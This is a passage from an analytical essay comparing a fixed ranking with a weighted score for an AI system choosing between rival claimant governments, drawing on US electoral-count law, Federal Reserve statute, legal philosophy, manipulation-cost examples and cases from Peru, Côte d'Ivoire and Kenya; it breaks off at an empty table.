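Americans choose their president through electors. Each state appoints electors, normally supporters of the candidate who won its popular vote, and the governor signs a certificate naming them. The electors vote in December, and Congress counts their votes in January. If two groups both claim to be a state's electors, Congress faces a small version of the problem of rival governments.

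This happened in 1876, when three southern states each sent two competing slates of electors and no law told Congress which to count. Congress set up a special commission for the occasion. The Cato Institute (2022) describes that commission as a deeply problematic precedent and says the dispute very nearly led to renewed civil war. Congress passed the Electoral Count Act in 1887 to avoid a repeat. Justia's *Counting electoral votes in Congress* (2021) reproduces the counting rule as it last stood. For a state with rival slates, it told Congress to proceed in this order:

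1. Count the electors chosen through the state's own procedure for resolving election disputes.
2. If two state bodies both claimed to have made that decision, count the electors whom both houses of Congress, voting separately, found to have the support of the lawful body.
3. If no state body had made such a decision, count the electors whom both houses considered lawful.
4. If the houses disagreed, count the electors whom the governor had certified.

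According to Justia's *Determination of controversy as to appointment of electors* (2021), the first step applied only if the state had followed laws it passed before election day and finished its procedure at least six days before the electors met. States called this deadline the "safe harbor".

The 1887 Act was therefore a ranking, but it left the hardest decisions to politicians. Members of Congress had to decide which state tribunal was lawful, and if they split along party lines, the governor's certification broke the tie. A governor who had certified the losing side could then prevail with the help of one friendly house. *State Implementation of the Electoral Count Reform Act* (2023), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, lists further weaknesses. The Act did not clearly limit the vice president's powers during the count or define the valid grounds for an objection. It also suggested that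 a state legislature could appoint electors itself after a "failed" election, but did not define the term. After the 2020 election, Donald Trump tried to use several of these gaps by pressing state legislators to appoint other electors and pressing Vice President Mike Pence to disqualify Joe Biden's electors.

The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 replaced them with a clearer ranking, set out in section 5(c) of the U.S. Code's *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2022). The governor must certify the state's electors at least six days before they meet, under laws that the state enacted before election day. Congress must treat this certificate as conclusive, with one exception. If, before the day the electors meet, a state or federal court orders the state to issue or revise a certificate, the new certificate supersedes all others. Congress must also accept the federal courts' decisions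 on any question of federal law about a certificate.

In 2024 the deadline for certificates was December 11 and the electors met on December 17. If a governor had certified the losing candidate's electors on December 10, the winner could have sued, and the courts would have had until December 16 to order a correct certificate. Campaign Legal Center's *FAQs on State Implementation of the Electoral Count Reform Act (ECRA)* describes this process as the law's answer to a governor who "goes rogue". A three-judge federal panel hears a candidate's claim under federal law, and the losing party can ask the Supreme Court to review the decision directly.

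Congress keeps a limited power to reject electoral votes. Members can object only on the ground that the state did not lawfully certify its electors or that an elector's vote was not "regularly given". An objection succeeds only if both houses uphold it.

| | 1887 Act | 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's certificate | Broke the tie when the houses disagreed about rival slates | Conclusive unless a court-ordered certificate replaces it |
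| Court decisions | Conclusive if they were part of the state's own final decision and came six days before the electors met | A court-ordered certificate prevails if the order comes before the day the electors meet |
| Signatures needed for an objection | One member of each house | One fifth of each house |
| Vice president | Powers unclear | No power to resolve disputes |
| Date for certifying electors | Optional, with protection for states that met it | Mandatory |

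The first two rows contain the change that matters most for the comparison with a score. The governor's decision used to settle a deadlock. Under the 2022 Act, the governor issues a certificate first and a court can overrule it, so a state should have only one valid certificate by the time Congress meets.

The reform shows that legislators with a recent dispute in mind preferred a stricter ranking to more discretion. There is less evidence of how the ranking performs when someone challenges it. When the Congressional Research Service published *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* in December 2024, nobody had yet used the fast route through the federal courts. The report does describe a simpler test from 2020, when people in some states sent Congress documents that purported to be electoral votes but had no certificate from the state's executive. Officials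 left them out of the count without having to weigh them against anything.

The Act also ranks only two of the four signals, a court order and a certificate. It leaves out foreign recognition and military control, presumably because Congress did not expect either to be in dispute.

### Protecting the bank that pays

Rankings can also protect a third party that holds property for a state and doesn't know which claimant to pay. Congress created such a rule for the Federal Reserve Banks in April 1941, when Germany occupied much of Europe and several European governments were working from London. The text appears in the Federal Reserve's *Section 25B. Jurisdiction of suits*, which lawyers cite as 12 U.S.C. 632. It protects a Reserve Bank under three conditions:

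- The bank holds the property in the name of a foreign state that the United States recognizes, or of that state's central bank.
- A representative whom the US Secretary of State recognizes as accredited by that state has certified to the Secretary who may control the property.
- The Secretary has accepted that person's authority and certified it to the bank.

If the bank then pays that person, or anyone that person names, the payment is "conclusively presumed to be lawful" and the bank has no further liability for the property. The rule covers gold, currency, deposits and securities, among other things. A parallel paragraph protects insured commercial banks.

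The bank therefore doesn't have to compare the claimants. The English judge in the Somali rice case had to consider four factors, whereas a Reserve Bank with the Secretary's certificate can pay the same day. Without a certificate, it would pay at its own risk, so it has a good reason to hold the money.

This ranking puts recognition first and counts only recognition by the United States. A ruling by the foreign country's supreme court has no effect unless it persuades the Secretary. That may suit an American bank, which needs one clear answer from its own government, but it would be a poor rule for the disputed country's central bank, because whoever Washington preferred could collect the reserves. The statute also discharges only the bank, so it doesn't prevent the rival claimant from pursuing the person who received the money.

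The people responsible for an AI system in a central bank might want similar protection. If the legislature had published an order of priority in advance, they could prove they had followed it with two or three documents. If they used a weighted score, they would have to defend every weight against a claimant who had just lost a country's reserves because of it. However, a ranking alone does not protect anyone from liability, and the Reserve Banks are safe because Congress passed a law that protects them.

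### Who chooses the order

Someone has to decide that the court comes first, and Hart's theory implies that this decision cannot rest on a further legal rule. In his example, an Oxfordshire County Council by-law is valid because a minister's order authorized it, the order because a statute authorized it, and the statute because Parliament enacted it. The chain stops at the rule that Parliament's enactments are law, which Hart calls a rule of recognition. In his view, this rule is neither valid nor invalid and exists only because officials use it. He compares it to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre, so nobody could check it against another standard. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, people who disagree about the rule of recognition itself "are out of rules".

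A designer can respond by copying the order that the country's officials followed before the dispute instead of inventing one. The 2022 Act similarly requires states to appoint electors under laws enacted before election day. Designers can't copy the weights for a score in this way, because constitutions often make one body's decision final but don't state how much weight a foreign government should have relative to an electoral commission.

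A ranking taken from the constitution works well if both claimants accept the constitution and disagree about the vote count. After a coup, one claimant may have suspended the constitution and appointed new judges under new rules. Each side then has its own top criterion, and a ranking taken from the old constitution will always favor the old government.

Hart's account helps to show when this should stop. He argues that people who ask whether a rule is legally valid normally assume that its legal system is one people generally obey. If officials and citizens disregard the system's rules completely enough and for long enough, it is no longer the law of that society. His example is a White Russian exile who still claims property under the tsars' inheritance rules. The claim has meaning, but it is ordinarily as pointless as scoring a game by rules the players have abandoned.

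Effective control therefore matters in two ways. Within a legal system, it can reasonably be the lowest signal, because a general who seizes the ministries does not immediately become president. Over many years, however, control can replace the legal system the ranking belongs to. A fixed list of four signals cannot represent this, and Hart does not say how many years it takes. A hold can cover the first weeks or months, but eventually somebody outside the system has to decide whether the old order still applies.

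### Silent, divided and overreaching courts

If the court has not ruled, the next signal in the ranking is the certificate. Relying on it is sensible when nobody has brought a case, but risky while judges are still hearing one, because the central bank might release the reserves a day before the ruling. American law deals with this risk by setting a deadline after which a new court order no longer overrides the certificate.

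Deadlines also have drawbacks. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), the US Supreme Court ended Florida's manual recount partly because it might have made the state miss the safe-harbor date. In 2020 Wisconsin missed that date, and its supreme court settled the result less than an hour before the electors were due to meet. Congress counted the state's votes anyway. The new deadline is mandatory, but according to the Yale Law Journal essay, the 2022 Act specifies no consequence for missing it. The possible outcomes it considers range from nothing to "abject pandemonium". A recount can also finish after the electors have voted, as Hawaii's did in 1960.

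When two courts contradict each other, they usually belong to one hierarchy, so the ranking can use the decision of the highest court that has ruled. The 2022 Act relies on this hierarchy by making federal court rulings conclusive on federal questions and allowing a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. It also preserves existing claims in state courts, so two cases about the same certificate can proceed at once. The hierarchy then helps only if the appeals finish in time.

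No appeal can resolve the conflict if each claimant has its own supreme court. A hold is then safer than coding the court signal as 0 and letting the certificate decide, because that rule would let a claimant who holds the certificate and loses in court cancel the ruling by setting up a second court. The exception is when the law in force before the dispute makes clear which court is the real one.

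A court can also go beyond its powers. Suppose judges hearing a challenge to the count abolish elections and name a president for life. Raz's theory does not require officials to obey the ruling, because a pre-emptive reason excludes only the considerations within its scope. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's workplace example, a manager's instruction may override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the instruction is dangerous or immoral.

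It is hard to say where that scope ends. In *The Challenge and Possible Replies*, the legal philosopher Noam Gur examines cases in which people ought to disobey a directive for moral reasons. If the directive was supposed to exclude those reasons, then the pre-emption account is incomplete. Gur considers two possible replies, that the body had no authority in such a case or that the moral reasons were outside the scope of what it could exclude. *Pre-emptive reasons, dispositions, and the authority of law* assesses Gur's criticism and also treats these cases as a serious challenge.

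Both replies could be turned into checks that a system makes before it accepts a ruling. It could check whether the law in force before the dispute gave this court power over this kind of case, and whether the ruling is final. It should not check whether the judges counted the votes correctly, because that would reopen the question they were there to settle. In practice, it is hard to separate the court's power from the merits of its ruling. If a court changes the winner by annulling a whole region's votes, supporters of the ruling will call it a finding about fraud, and opponents will say the court had no such power. Every check gives the losing side something to dispute, which is a reason to have few of them and to hold when one is in serious doubt.

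Some theorists avoid the problem by treating an authoritative decision as an especially strong reason rather than one that excludes other reasons. A designer could represent this by giving the court's ruling a large but finite weight. The result would differ from the ranking only when somebody adds a new consideration heavy enough to outweigh the ruling, such as evidence that a claimant plans a massacre.

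Heidi Hurd argues that practical authority is incoherent and that political authorities can at most be reliable guides to the duties people already have. If that is right, the court is like an expert witness, and its ruling belongs in the score with a finite weight. The practical reasons for a ranking would remain, because officials would still need to agree on whom to obey and banks would still want protection when they pay.

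### What is left for the lower signals

Under a ranking, the lower signals decide very few of the possible patterns. Of the 81 patterns that four signals can form, the court alone decides 54, certification 18, recognition 6 and effective control 2, and in the last one every signal is silent. These counts don't show how often each signal would decide a real dispute, since a court may stay silent for much of it. But once the court has ruled, the output would stay the same even if every foreign government rejected the ruling.

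Defenders of the ranking would say that the lower signals have already been considered. The judges examined the certificate, and anyone with further evidence about the count could have presented it to them. Recognition also has a separate use outside the country, where it affects who can collect state property and who speaks at the United Nations. Counting it when deciding the domestic question would let foreign governments help choose a president whom the country's own institutions had rejected.

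This reply assumes that the judges weighed the evidence honestly. If one claimant has captured the court, the court's ruling may reflect none of the reasons it was supposed to, and Raz's argument for deferring to it fails. The lower signals are then the only independent evidence left, and a strict ranking gives them no weight when they are most useful.

Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 is the hard case for the ranking, because putting the court first means obeying Gbagbo. A defender of the ranking can accept that result, or argue that the Constitutional Council exceeded its powers and that its decision should not have counted. The second answer is more attractive, but it has to rest on Ivorian law as it stood before the vote, because a designer who infers from other states' support for Ouattara that the Council exceeded its powers has ranked recognition above the court.

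## Which design is harder to manipulate

A claimant can manipulate either design through capture, which means gaining control of an institution that issues a signal so that the signal favors whoever controls it. The designs differ in how much a claimant has to capture. Capturing the court is enough to defeat the ranking, while manipulating a score involves capturing the institutions behind it.

A design's resistance to manipulation is the least effort a losing claimant needs to change the output by capturing signals. Effort here can include money, threats, favors and time. These have no common unit, so the effort figures below are invented, like the reliabilities used earlier.

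### What it costs to change the output

Suppose all four signals favor A. B would have to spend 5 units to capture the court, 4 to capture certification, 9 to win over enough foreign governments and 8 to take effective control.

Under a court-first ranking, B wins by capturing the court, at a cost of 5. Under the score, with the log-odds weights derived earlier, capturing the court is not enough, because its factor of 9 is smaller than the other three signals' combined factor of 18. B needs a second signal, and certification is the cheapest. The court and certification together outweigh recognition and control by 36 to 4.5, so B wins at a total cost of 9.

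If the court is harder to capture, the ranking can become harder to manipulate than the score. Suppose capturing the court takes 30 units of resources. Manipulating the ranking then also takes 30, but manipulating the score takes only 21, because B can capture the other three signals instead, and their combined weight of 18 exceeds the court's 9.

With these weights, the ranking is harder to manipulate than the score only if capturing the court costs more than 21, the total cost of capturing the other three signals. Every other way for B to win under the score requires capturing the court and at least one more signal, which costs more than capturing the court alone. With other weights, too, a ranking is harder to manipulate than a score only if some group of lower-ranked signals outweighs the top signal and costs less to capture.

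A margin for holding removes even this advantage. With the margin derived earlier, the system acts only when the odds on one claimant are better than 4 to 1. If B captures the three lower signals but not the court, the odds on B are only 2 to 1, so the system holds. To be obeyed, B needs the court and either certification or recognition, however hard the court is to capture.

| Price of the court | Ranking | Score | Score with a 4-to-1 margin |
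|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 17 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| 21 | 21 | 21 | 25 |
| 30 | 30 | 21 | 34 |

However, the margin also makes it cheaper to stop the system from acting for A. If B captures only the court, at a cost of 5, the odds on A fall to 2 to 1 and the system does not act. If the court is too expensive, B can get the same result by capturing certification and recognition for 13. This may be enough for a claimant who only wants to keep the reserves from a rival.

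*How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) studies a general version of this problem, in which each voter can have a weight and a price, and a briber with a fixed budget wants a particular candidate to win. The paper proves that deciding whether the budget is large enough is NP-complete when voters have both weights and prices, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. That difficulty offers no protection here, because four signals form only 15 possible sets to capture, and a claimant can compare them all by hand.

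### What judges cost in Peru

Records of what people have paid to capture institutions are rare, but some exist for Peru. In the 1990s its secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and television owners on behalf of President Alberto Fujimori. He demanded receipts and videotaped the meetings. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000.

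In Peru, Vladimiro Montesinos paid most judges on the higher courts between $5,000 and $10,000 a month, two or three times their official salaries, though the records for judges are incomplete. At those rates, three Supreme Court judges would have cost him at most $30,000 a month. He paid one television station, Channel 2, $500,000 a month.

McMillan and Zoido attribute much of this gap to the number of people Montesinos had to bribe. He needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges, because the court decided cases by majority, and he could replace a judge who asked for too much with a cheaper colleague. Any television channel he had not bought could expose him on its own, so he had to buy every widely watched channel, and each owner could bargain. The government had also made judges easier to pressure. By 1997, 73% of the judiciary held only provisional posts, and the government could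 dismiss them.

A court's legal importance is therefore a poor guide to how expensive it is to capture. A constitution may give the final decision to a supreme court of three badly paid judges with insecure jobs. The price of 5 is more realistic there than the price of 30, and a court-first ranking is cheaper to manipulate than the alternative.

### When one person controls several signals

Adding up the prices assumes that B must pay for each signal separately. Montesinos offered one Supreme Court judge, Alipio Montes de Oca, the presidency of the National Elections Board and an extra $10,000 a month. An ally who moves from one institution to the other can bring influence over both. If B could buy the court and certification together for 6 instead of 9, manipulating the score would cost 6 and manipulating the ranking 5, so most of the score's advantage would be gone.

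Capturing one institution can also make the next easier to capture. In 1997 Channel 2, not yet under Montesinos's control, reported that his income far exceeded his government salary. The Interior Ministry responded by stripping the channel's majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship, which the law required for owning a channel. A compliant judge then gave control to minority shareholders who depended on Montesinos. A captured supreme court could similarly remove electoral commissioners and let B appoint new ones.

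A sitting president may already control several signals. If he commands the army, he already has effective control. In the example, the court and effective control together narrowly outweigh certification and recognition. He then has to secure only the court under either design, so each design costs 5 to manipulate.

A designer should work out separately how hard each design would be for each likely claimant to manipulate. A score protects well against an outsider who has to buy support on every factor it counts. It protects less against an incumbent who appointed the judges and the commissioners. If he controls the court, the commission and the army, he wins under both designs even if every foreign government objects.

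### Attacks on the score

A score is vulnerable to padding, in which someone adds near-copies of a signal so that it counts more than once. Suppose A has the court and certification, with a combined factor of 36, and B has recognition and control, with 4.5. B's supporters persuade the designer to replace recognition with three entries: recognition by individual states, a seat in the regional organization and a seat at the United Nations. If each gets recognition's old factor of 3, B's total becomes 3 × 3 × 3 × 1.5 = 40.5, and B wins without gaining anything new.

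Much the same governments decide all three facts, so agreement among the facts is worth far less than a factor of 27. A designer who wants to be thorough may still add all three without any pressure, because they are different facts and each sounds reasonable as an entry. A correction for overlapping errors would remove most of the advantage of padding, but nobody knows how large the correction should be. Under a court-first ranking, extra entries below the court change nothing once the court has ruled.

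B can also go after the person who sets the weights. This may be the easiest attack, because B doesn't have to interfere with any institution. Nobody has measured the reliabilities, so an official who lowers the court's from 0.90 to 0.88 can defend either number. Someone could also attack a ranking by changing its order, but outsiders would notice if certification moved above the supreme court, and they could compare the new order with the constitution.

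A close score creates another problem, because any signal can decide the result. Suppose the court and control favor B and the other two signals favor A, so that B leads 13.5 to 12. A can take the lead by capturing either of B's signals, including control, which has the smallest weight. The score therefore gives A a reason to send armed supporters into the ministries. Under a ranking, A would gain nothing by doing so, at least in the central bank's system.

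### Attacks on the ranking

A ranking that puts judges first concentrates pressure on them. Once they have ruled, or are about to, no other signal can help the losing side, so it directs all its money and threats at a handful of people. Those judges may need bodyguards, secure salaries and a safe place to meet, and a designer who chooses a ranking relies on someone else to provide these protections.

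An attacker may also find it easier to stop a court from ruling than to control it. Suppose the judges are so independent that capturing the court takes 30 units of effort, but B can prevent a ruling with 3, perhaps by blocking the building or frightening enough judges to prevent a quorum. The ranking then moves on to certification, which B captures with 4 more, for a total of 7 instead of 30.

The same trick is less effective against the score. With the court silent, certification has a factor of 4, while recognition and control have a combined factor of 4.5. B therefore has to take control as well, for a total of 3 + 4 + 8 = 15.

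A ranking can avoid this by pausing while a case is pending, instead of treating the court as having no opinion. B's 3 units then get him only a delay. But if B already holds office, a delay may be all he wants, so the pause needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires.

### Giving manipulable signals less weight

Banks, search engines and universities use data that people try to game. Economists have studied how to weight such data, and some of their results apply to scoring rival governments.

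Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a designer who wants to estimate a quality *η*, such as how relevant a website is to a search. The designer sees only a measure *x*, which the site's owner can inflate, and gives the site a ranking that rises by *β* for each unit of *x*. The owner responds to this incentive, so that

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *γ* is the owner's gaming ability and *m* is how easy the measure is to manipulate. A larger *β* makes inflation more rewarding. Because some owners are better at it than others, the measure then reveals less about quality.

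In the paper's main numerical example, quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, and *m* and both variances equal 1. If the designer adjusts for the average amount of inflation, the average squared error is (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴. The first term is the error from giving the data too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming.

| How the designer chooses *β* | *β* | Average squared error |
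|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses the data as if nobody gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until *β* fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best *β* | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Here, a designer who ignores gaming does no better than one who ignores the data. Re-estimating fixes most of the problem, but it is best to rely on the data even less than the estimates imply. Reducing *β* slightly from 0.68 hardly worsens the use of the data but noticeably reduces gaming.

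The designer has to keep *β* at 0.59 even after people respond by gaming less. Their response improves the data, which would lead the designer to prefer 0.74, but if people expect that change, the benefit disappears. In a dispute over government, this is an argument for fixing the weights beforehand and against raising the court's weight later on the grounds that no one appears to have interfered with the judges.

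When there are several kinds of data, Frankel and Kartik suggest discounting the easiest to manipulate the most. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball 2019) works out this case. The best score gives some features less weight than they would deserve after the fact, to discourage gaming, and gives others more, so that the score is still correct on average. If the errors in the features are uncorrelated, every feature keeps a positive weight. The discount is larger for features that people differ more in their ability to distort. It is also larger for features that would be more informative without gaming, which in the invented country means the court.

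These models assume that the designer uses a linear rule and can commit to it. They also assume that the damage comes from differences in people's ability to game the data, since a designer could subtract a distortion that was the same for everyone. Frankel and Kartik's designer cares only about accuracy, but a country also suffers when someone bribes its judges.

Applying the advice to rival governments takes more care because the output is a choice between two claimants rather than a point on a sliding scale. A small change in a weight affects B's incentives only if it changes which sets of signals win. Following the advice can also backfire. Certification is the easiest signal to capture in the example, so a designer might reduce its factor from 4 to just under 2. The other three signals would then no longer outweigh the court, so the court would decide alone and the manipulation cost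 would fall from 9 to 5.

A designer who cared only about manipulation could weight each signal by the difficulty of capturing it: 5 for the court, 4 for certification, 9 for recognition and 8 for control. B would then need signals worth more than half of the total of 26. The easiest such set is the court and recognition, with a combined difficulty of 14. Equal weights would make it even harder for B to win if the system holds on a tie, because B would need three signals. The easiest three are the court, certification and control, with a combined difficulty of 17. However, B could force a hold by capturing only the court and certification, with a combined difficulty of 9, compared with 13 under the difficulty-based weights.

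Both choices reduce accuracy when nobody manipulates anything. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, and counting ties as half right, the price-based weights pick the right claimant in 85.4% of disputes and equal weights in 86.4%, compared with 91.8% for the log-odds score. Being hard to capture doesn't make recognition and control good evidence of who is entitled to govern.

### Keeping the weights secret

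If claimants didn't know the weights, they couldn't work out the easiest way to manipulate the result. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies this idea for employees and organizations. One of its examples is the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools, which published its weights, including 25% for selectivity and 20% for graduates' employment. Some schools enrolled fewer full-time students to raise their median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates.

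In the paper's model, an agent works on two tasks, and only he knows which is easier for him. If he knows how each task is rewarded, he neglects one of them, and no menu of simple published contracts can prevent this for both kinds of agent. The employer can instead choose at random between two pay formulas, each favoring a different task, without telling the agent which will apply. An agent who dislikes risk will then work on both tasks, much as students revise the whole syllabus when they don't know the exam questions.

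A secret scheme works better than the best published one only if the agent has private information and dislikes risk enough, and the employer highly values balanced effort. Even then it may work less well, because the employer has to compensate the agent for the uncertainty.

Keeping the choice of design secret raises the cost of a certain win in some cases. Suppose the designer secretly tosses a coin to choose between the ranking and the score. If capturing the court costs 5, B can capture the court and certification for 9 and win under both designs, so secrecy adds nothing to the score's protection. If capturing the court costs 30, a certain win costs 34, more than under either design alone. But B could instead spend 21 on the other three signals for an even chance of winning.

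Whether the secret deters B therefore depends on his attitude to risk. A hospital manager worried about next year's budget may be cautious, but a claimant who expects prison or exile if he loses may be willing to take an even chance. The aim also differs, since an employer wants effort on every task, but no one wants a claimant to spread his bribes evenly over the courts and the electoral commission.

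Ball's results also weaken the case for keeping the weights secret, since in that model random linear scores do no better than fixed ones. Somebody also has to know the weights, and that person becomes another target. A claimant who learns the weights has an advantage over a rival who doesn't.

### Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11

In Côte d'Ivoire, Gbagbo had the support of the Constitutional Council and the army, while Ouattara had the electoral commission's result and most foreign recognition. The United Nations, which had its own mandate to certify the election, also confirmed that Ouattara had won.

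If we set aside the UN's certification for now, both designs pick Gbagbo with the example weights, though the score favors him by only 13.5 to 12. As president he already had the army, so he only needed to capture the Council.

The score switches to Ouattara once the Council's reliability falls below 8/9, or about 0.889. At 8/9 the two sides tie, because the Council's factor is 8 and 8 × 1.5 equals the 12 on the other side. The ranking gives the same answer whatever the Council's reliability is.

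This supports giving a manipulable court less weight. If the designer had assumed a reliability of 0.875 instead of 0.90 for the Council, the Council and the army would no longer have been enough for Gbagbo to win. He would have needed the electoral commission too, which would have raised his manipulation cost from 5 to 9 under the assumptions above, with control free for the incumbent. But a change of 0.025 in a number nobody can measure would have decided who was president, and both sides would have had strong reason to pressure whoever chose it.

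The UN's certification shows how hard it can be to distinguish padding from evidence. If it were independent of the commission's result and equally reliable, Ouattara would lead 48 to 13.5. If it only repeated that result, it should add nothing, and Gbagbo would stay ahead. Even a little independent information would change the winner, since Ouattara takes the lead at a factor just above 1.125, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.53.

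I would expect honest designers to disagree about that number after the vote.

A designer who decides before the election whether to count the UN's certification, and how much weight to give it, at least does not know whom the decision will help.

### Kenya, 2017

In Kenya, a court ruled against the incumbent, contrary to the other signals. The electoral commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had won the August 8, 2017, election by 54.2% to 44.9%, according to The Round Table, a journal of Commonwealth affairs. His opponent, Raila Odinga, claimed that someone had manipulated the vote electronically. Foreign observers had praised the election, and the head of the Commonwealth's observer group called it "credible, transparent and inclusive".

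The Supreme Court had 14 days to decide. On September 1 it annulled the result by four votes to two, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Historic Judgment* (2017). Daily Monitor's *Kenya Supreme Court annuls Uhuru's win* (2017) reports that the majority found "irregularities and illegalities", notably in how the commission transmitted results. The majority found no evidence of misconduct by Kenyatta himself, and the two dissenting judges thought Odinga had not proved his case, according to The EastAfrican's *Kenya's Supreme Court annuls presidential poll results* (2017).

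The case shows a limit of comparing designs by how hard they are to manipulate. The calculations above started with all four signals favoring the rightful claimant, so anything that made the output harder to change was good. But a claimant may already have obtained a false certificate, and foreign governments may have believed it. An honest court can then correct the result alone under the ranking, but not under the score, because it cannot outweigh the other three signals.

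Kenya's ruling also fits neither design as written, because the court annulled the presidential result without declaring the challenger, Raila Odinga, the winner. In *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2017), the Supreme Court of Kenya declared the result "invalid, null and void" and ordered the commission to hold a new election within 60 days.

If a coder enters the ruling as a signal for Odinga, the ranking picks him even though no judge had found that he won. If the coder enters 0 for the ruling, the ranking moves down to certification and picks Kenyatta based on the certificate that the court had just annulled. If the coder also enters 0 for certification, only recognition and control remain, and Kenyatta had control as the sitting president. The weighted score picks Kenyatta under all three codings if recognition also favors him.

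An annulment therefore needs its own rule. The system could pause anything that depends on who won, while the serving government handles routine business until the new vote. Kenya held its new vote on October 26, within the court's deadline, except in 25 constituencies.

Without such a rule, a defeated incumbent could benefit just by persuading the judges to annul his opponent's victory, which may be easier than persuading them to declare him the winner. If foreign governments then waited for the new election before recognizing anyone, the first three signals would favor neither claimant, and a ranking would be decided by effective control, which he already has. Even with a hold, he would stay in office until the new vote, so the order for a new election has to set a deadline that he cannot extend.

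## Which design people can predict

Kenya's 2017 presidential election dispute was tense, but everyone knew from the start that the Supreme Court would decide it within 14 days. People affected by an AI system's choice between two presidents similarly need to know how the system will choose, so that they can work out whom it will obey before it acts.

### Who has to guess

A treasury official wants to know today whether the central bank's system will accept a transfer that claimant A's finance minister signs tomorrow. Voters and party lawyers need to know whose decision will count, so that they can take their evidence there. The claimants also use this knowledge to work out which institutions are worth winning over.

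Banks abroad also need to know which claimant to pay. In early 1988, Panama's cabinet had named a "Minister in Charge of the Presidency", while the United States still recognized Eric Delvalle as president. According to *Republic of Panama v. Republic Nat. Bank of NY*, Delvalle's ambassador wrote to four New York banks that Delvalle's government was the only lawful one. Delvalle also warned that Panama would not consider itself bound by transactions with the rival regime of General Manuel Noriega. A bank that paid the wrong side risked having to pay again.

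Some laws reduce that risk. California Financial Code section 1452 deals with claims from territory under an authority that the United States does not recognize. It provides for the claimant to give the bank a bond covering any loss from acting on the claim. The bank can then pay without predicting who will win, whereas an army officer who has to choose a side quickly has no such protection.

### Rules and standards

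Lawmakers can settle what a law requires before people act, or leave that to whoever judges them afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) calls the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because the driver finds out what "reasonable" meant only when a court decides.

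Rules usually take more effort to write than standards, since someone has to work out the details in advance, but they take less effort to use, both for people deciding what to do and for the judge who later applies them. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act in line with a law if they can find out how it applies to them with little effort or expense, which is an advantage of rules.

He treats a law's complexity as a separate question. A rule can be long and detailed, and a standard can be a single word. The table applies both distinctions to rival governments.

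| | Content fixed in advance | Content filled in during the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "Obey the claimant the supreme court names" | "Obey the legitimate government" |
| Complex | A score with published weights | "Consider the court, the certificate, recognition and control, then decide" |

A weighted score is a complicated rule if somebody fixes the weights before the dispute begins. It becomes more like a standard if its operator can adjust them afterwards. A ranking can also become more like a standard if nobody has specified which court's ruling counts or when that ruling is final. The US law on counting electoral votes is firmly a rule because it fixes both the order and the dates.

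Disputes over who governs are rare, but when one occurs, thousands of people need the answer in the same week. This favors a detailed rule, even though rarity would normally favor a standard because a seldom-used rule may not be worth the effort of writing. Under a standard, each person has to work out the answer separately, and they may reach different conclusions. The AI system would also have to decide what the standard requires, and a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs.

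### Why soldiers watch each other

Soldiers may have the most urgent need to predict which claimant a rule will favor. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. In *Seizing Power*, Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing.

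Singh argues that coup plotters succeed by convincing other officers that almost the whole army already supports them and that any resistance will be minor. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this view with the views that a coup is like a battle, which the side with more military power wins, and that it is like an election, which the more popular side wins. Plotters often try to convince other officers by seizing the main radio station. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh sums up the broadcast as "we have already succeeded".

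An officer may dislike both claimants and still join the side that seems to be winning. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019) quotes an interview in which Singh says that officers choosing a side want above all to avoid a civil war.

Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived one attempt, they all know it is fairly strong. They may then stay loyal however dissatisfied they become, because none expects the others to rebel.

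The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* questions how much coordination explains. It cites one of Singh's own cases, in which mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, and argues that loyalty mattered more than coordination there. Some soldiers will support one side whatever outcome they expect, but a coup can still depend on those who are waiting to see what happens.

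If those soldiers knew that an AI system running the army's payroll or communications would refuse the plotters' orders, they would have a reason to expect their colleagues to refuse too. Publishing the system's design can therefore influence the dispute the system is supposed to judge.

This affects the score more than the ranking, because one of the score's inputs is effective control, which depends on what soldiers do. Suppose the court has ruled for B, certification and recognition favor A, and the army has not chosen a side. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, two outcomes are possible:

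- Officers expect the system to obey B, so they side with him. The court and control then outweigh certification and recognition by 13.5 to 12, and the system obeys B.
- Officers expect the system to obey A, so they side with A. The other three signals then outweigh the court by 18 to 9, and the system obeys A.

Either expectation comes true if enough officers share it, so an officer who knows the exact weights still can't predict the result without knowing what the others expect. Under a ranking that puts the court first, the system obeys B whatever the army does.

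The other three signals can form 27 combinations. Control can change the result in five of them under the score but in only one under the ranking, when none of the other three signals favors either claim.

The ranking is predictable only if people know what the court decided. Plotters who hold the radio station can read out a forged ruling, and an officer in a barracks at midnight cannot easily check it. A score gives some protection against this, but mainly in easy cases. The table shows how many officers would predict the wrong output if each had a 5% chance of hearing the opposite of the truth about each signal, with independent errors.

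| | Ranking | Score |
|---|---|---|
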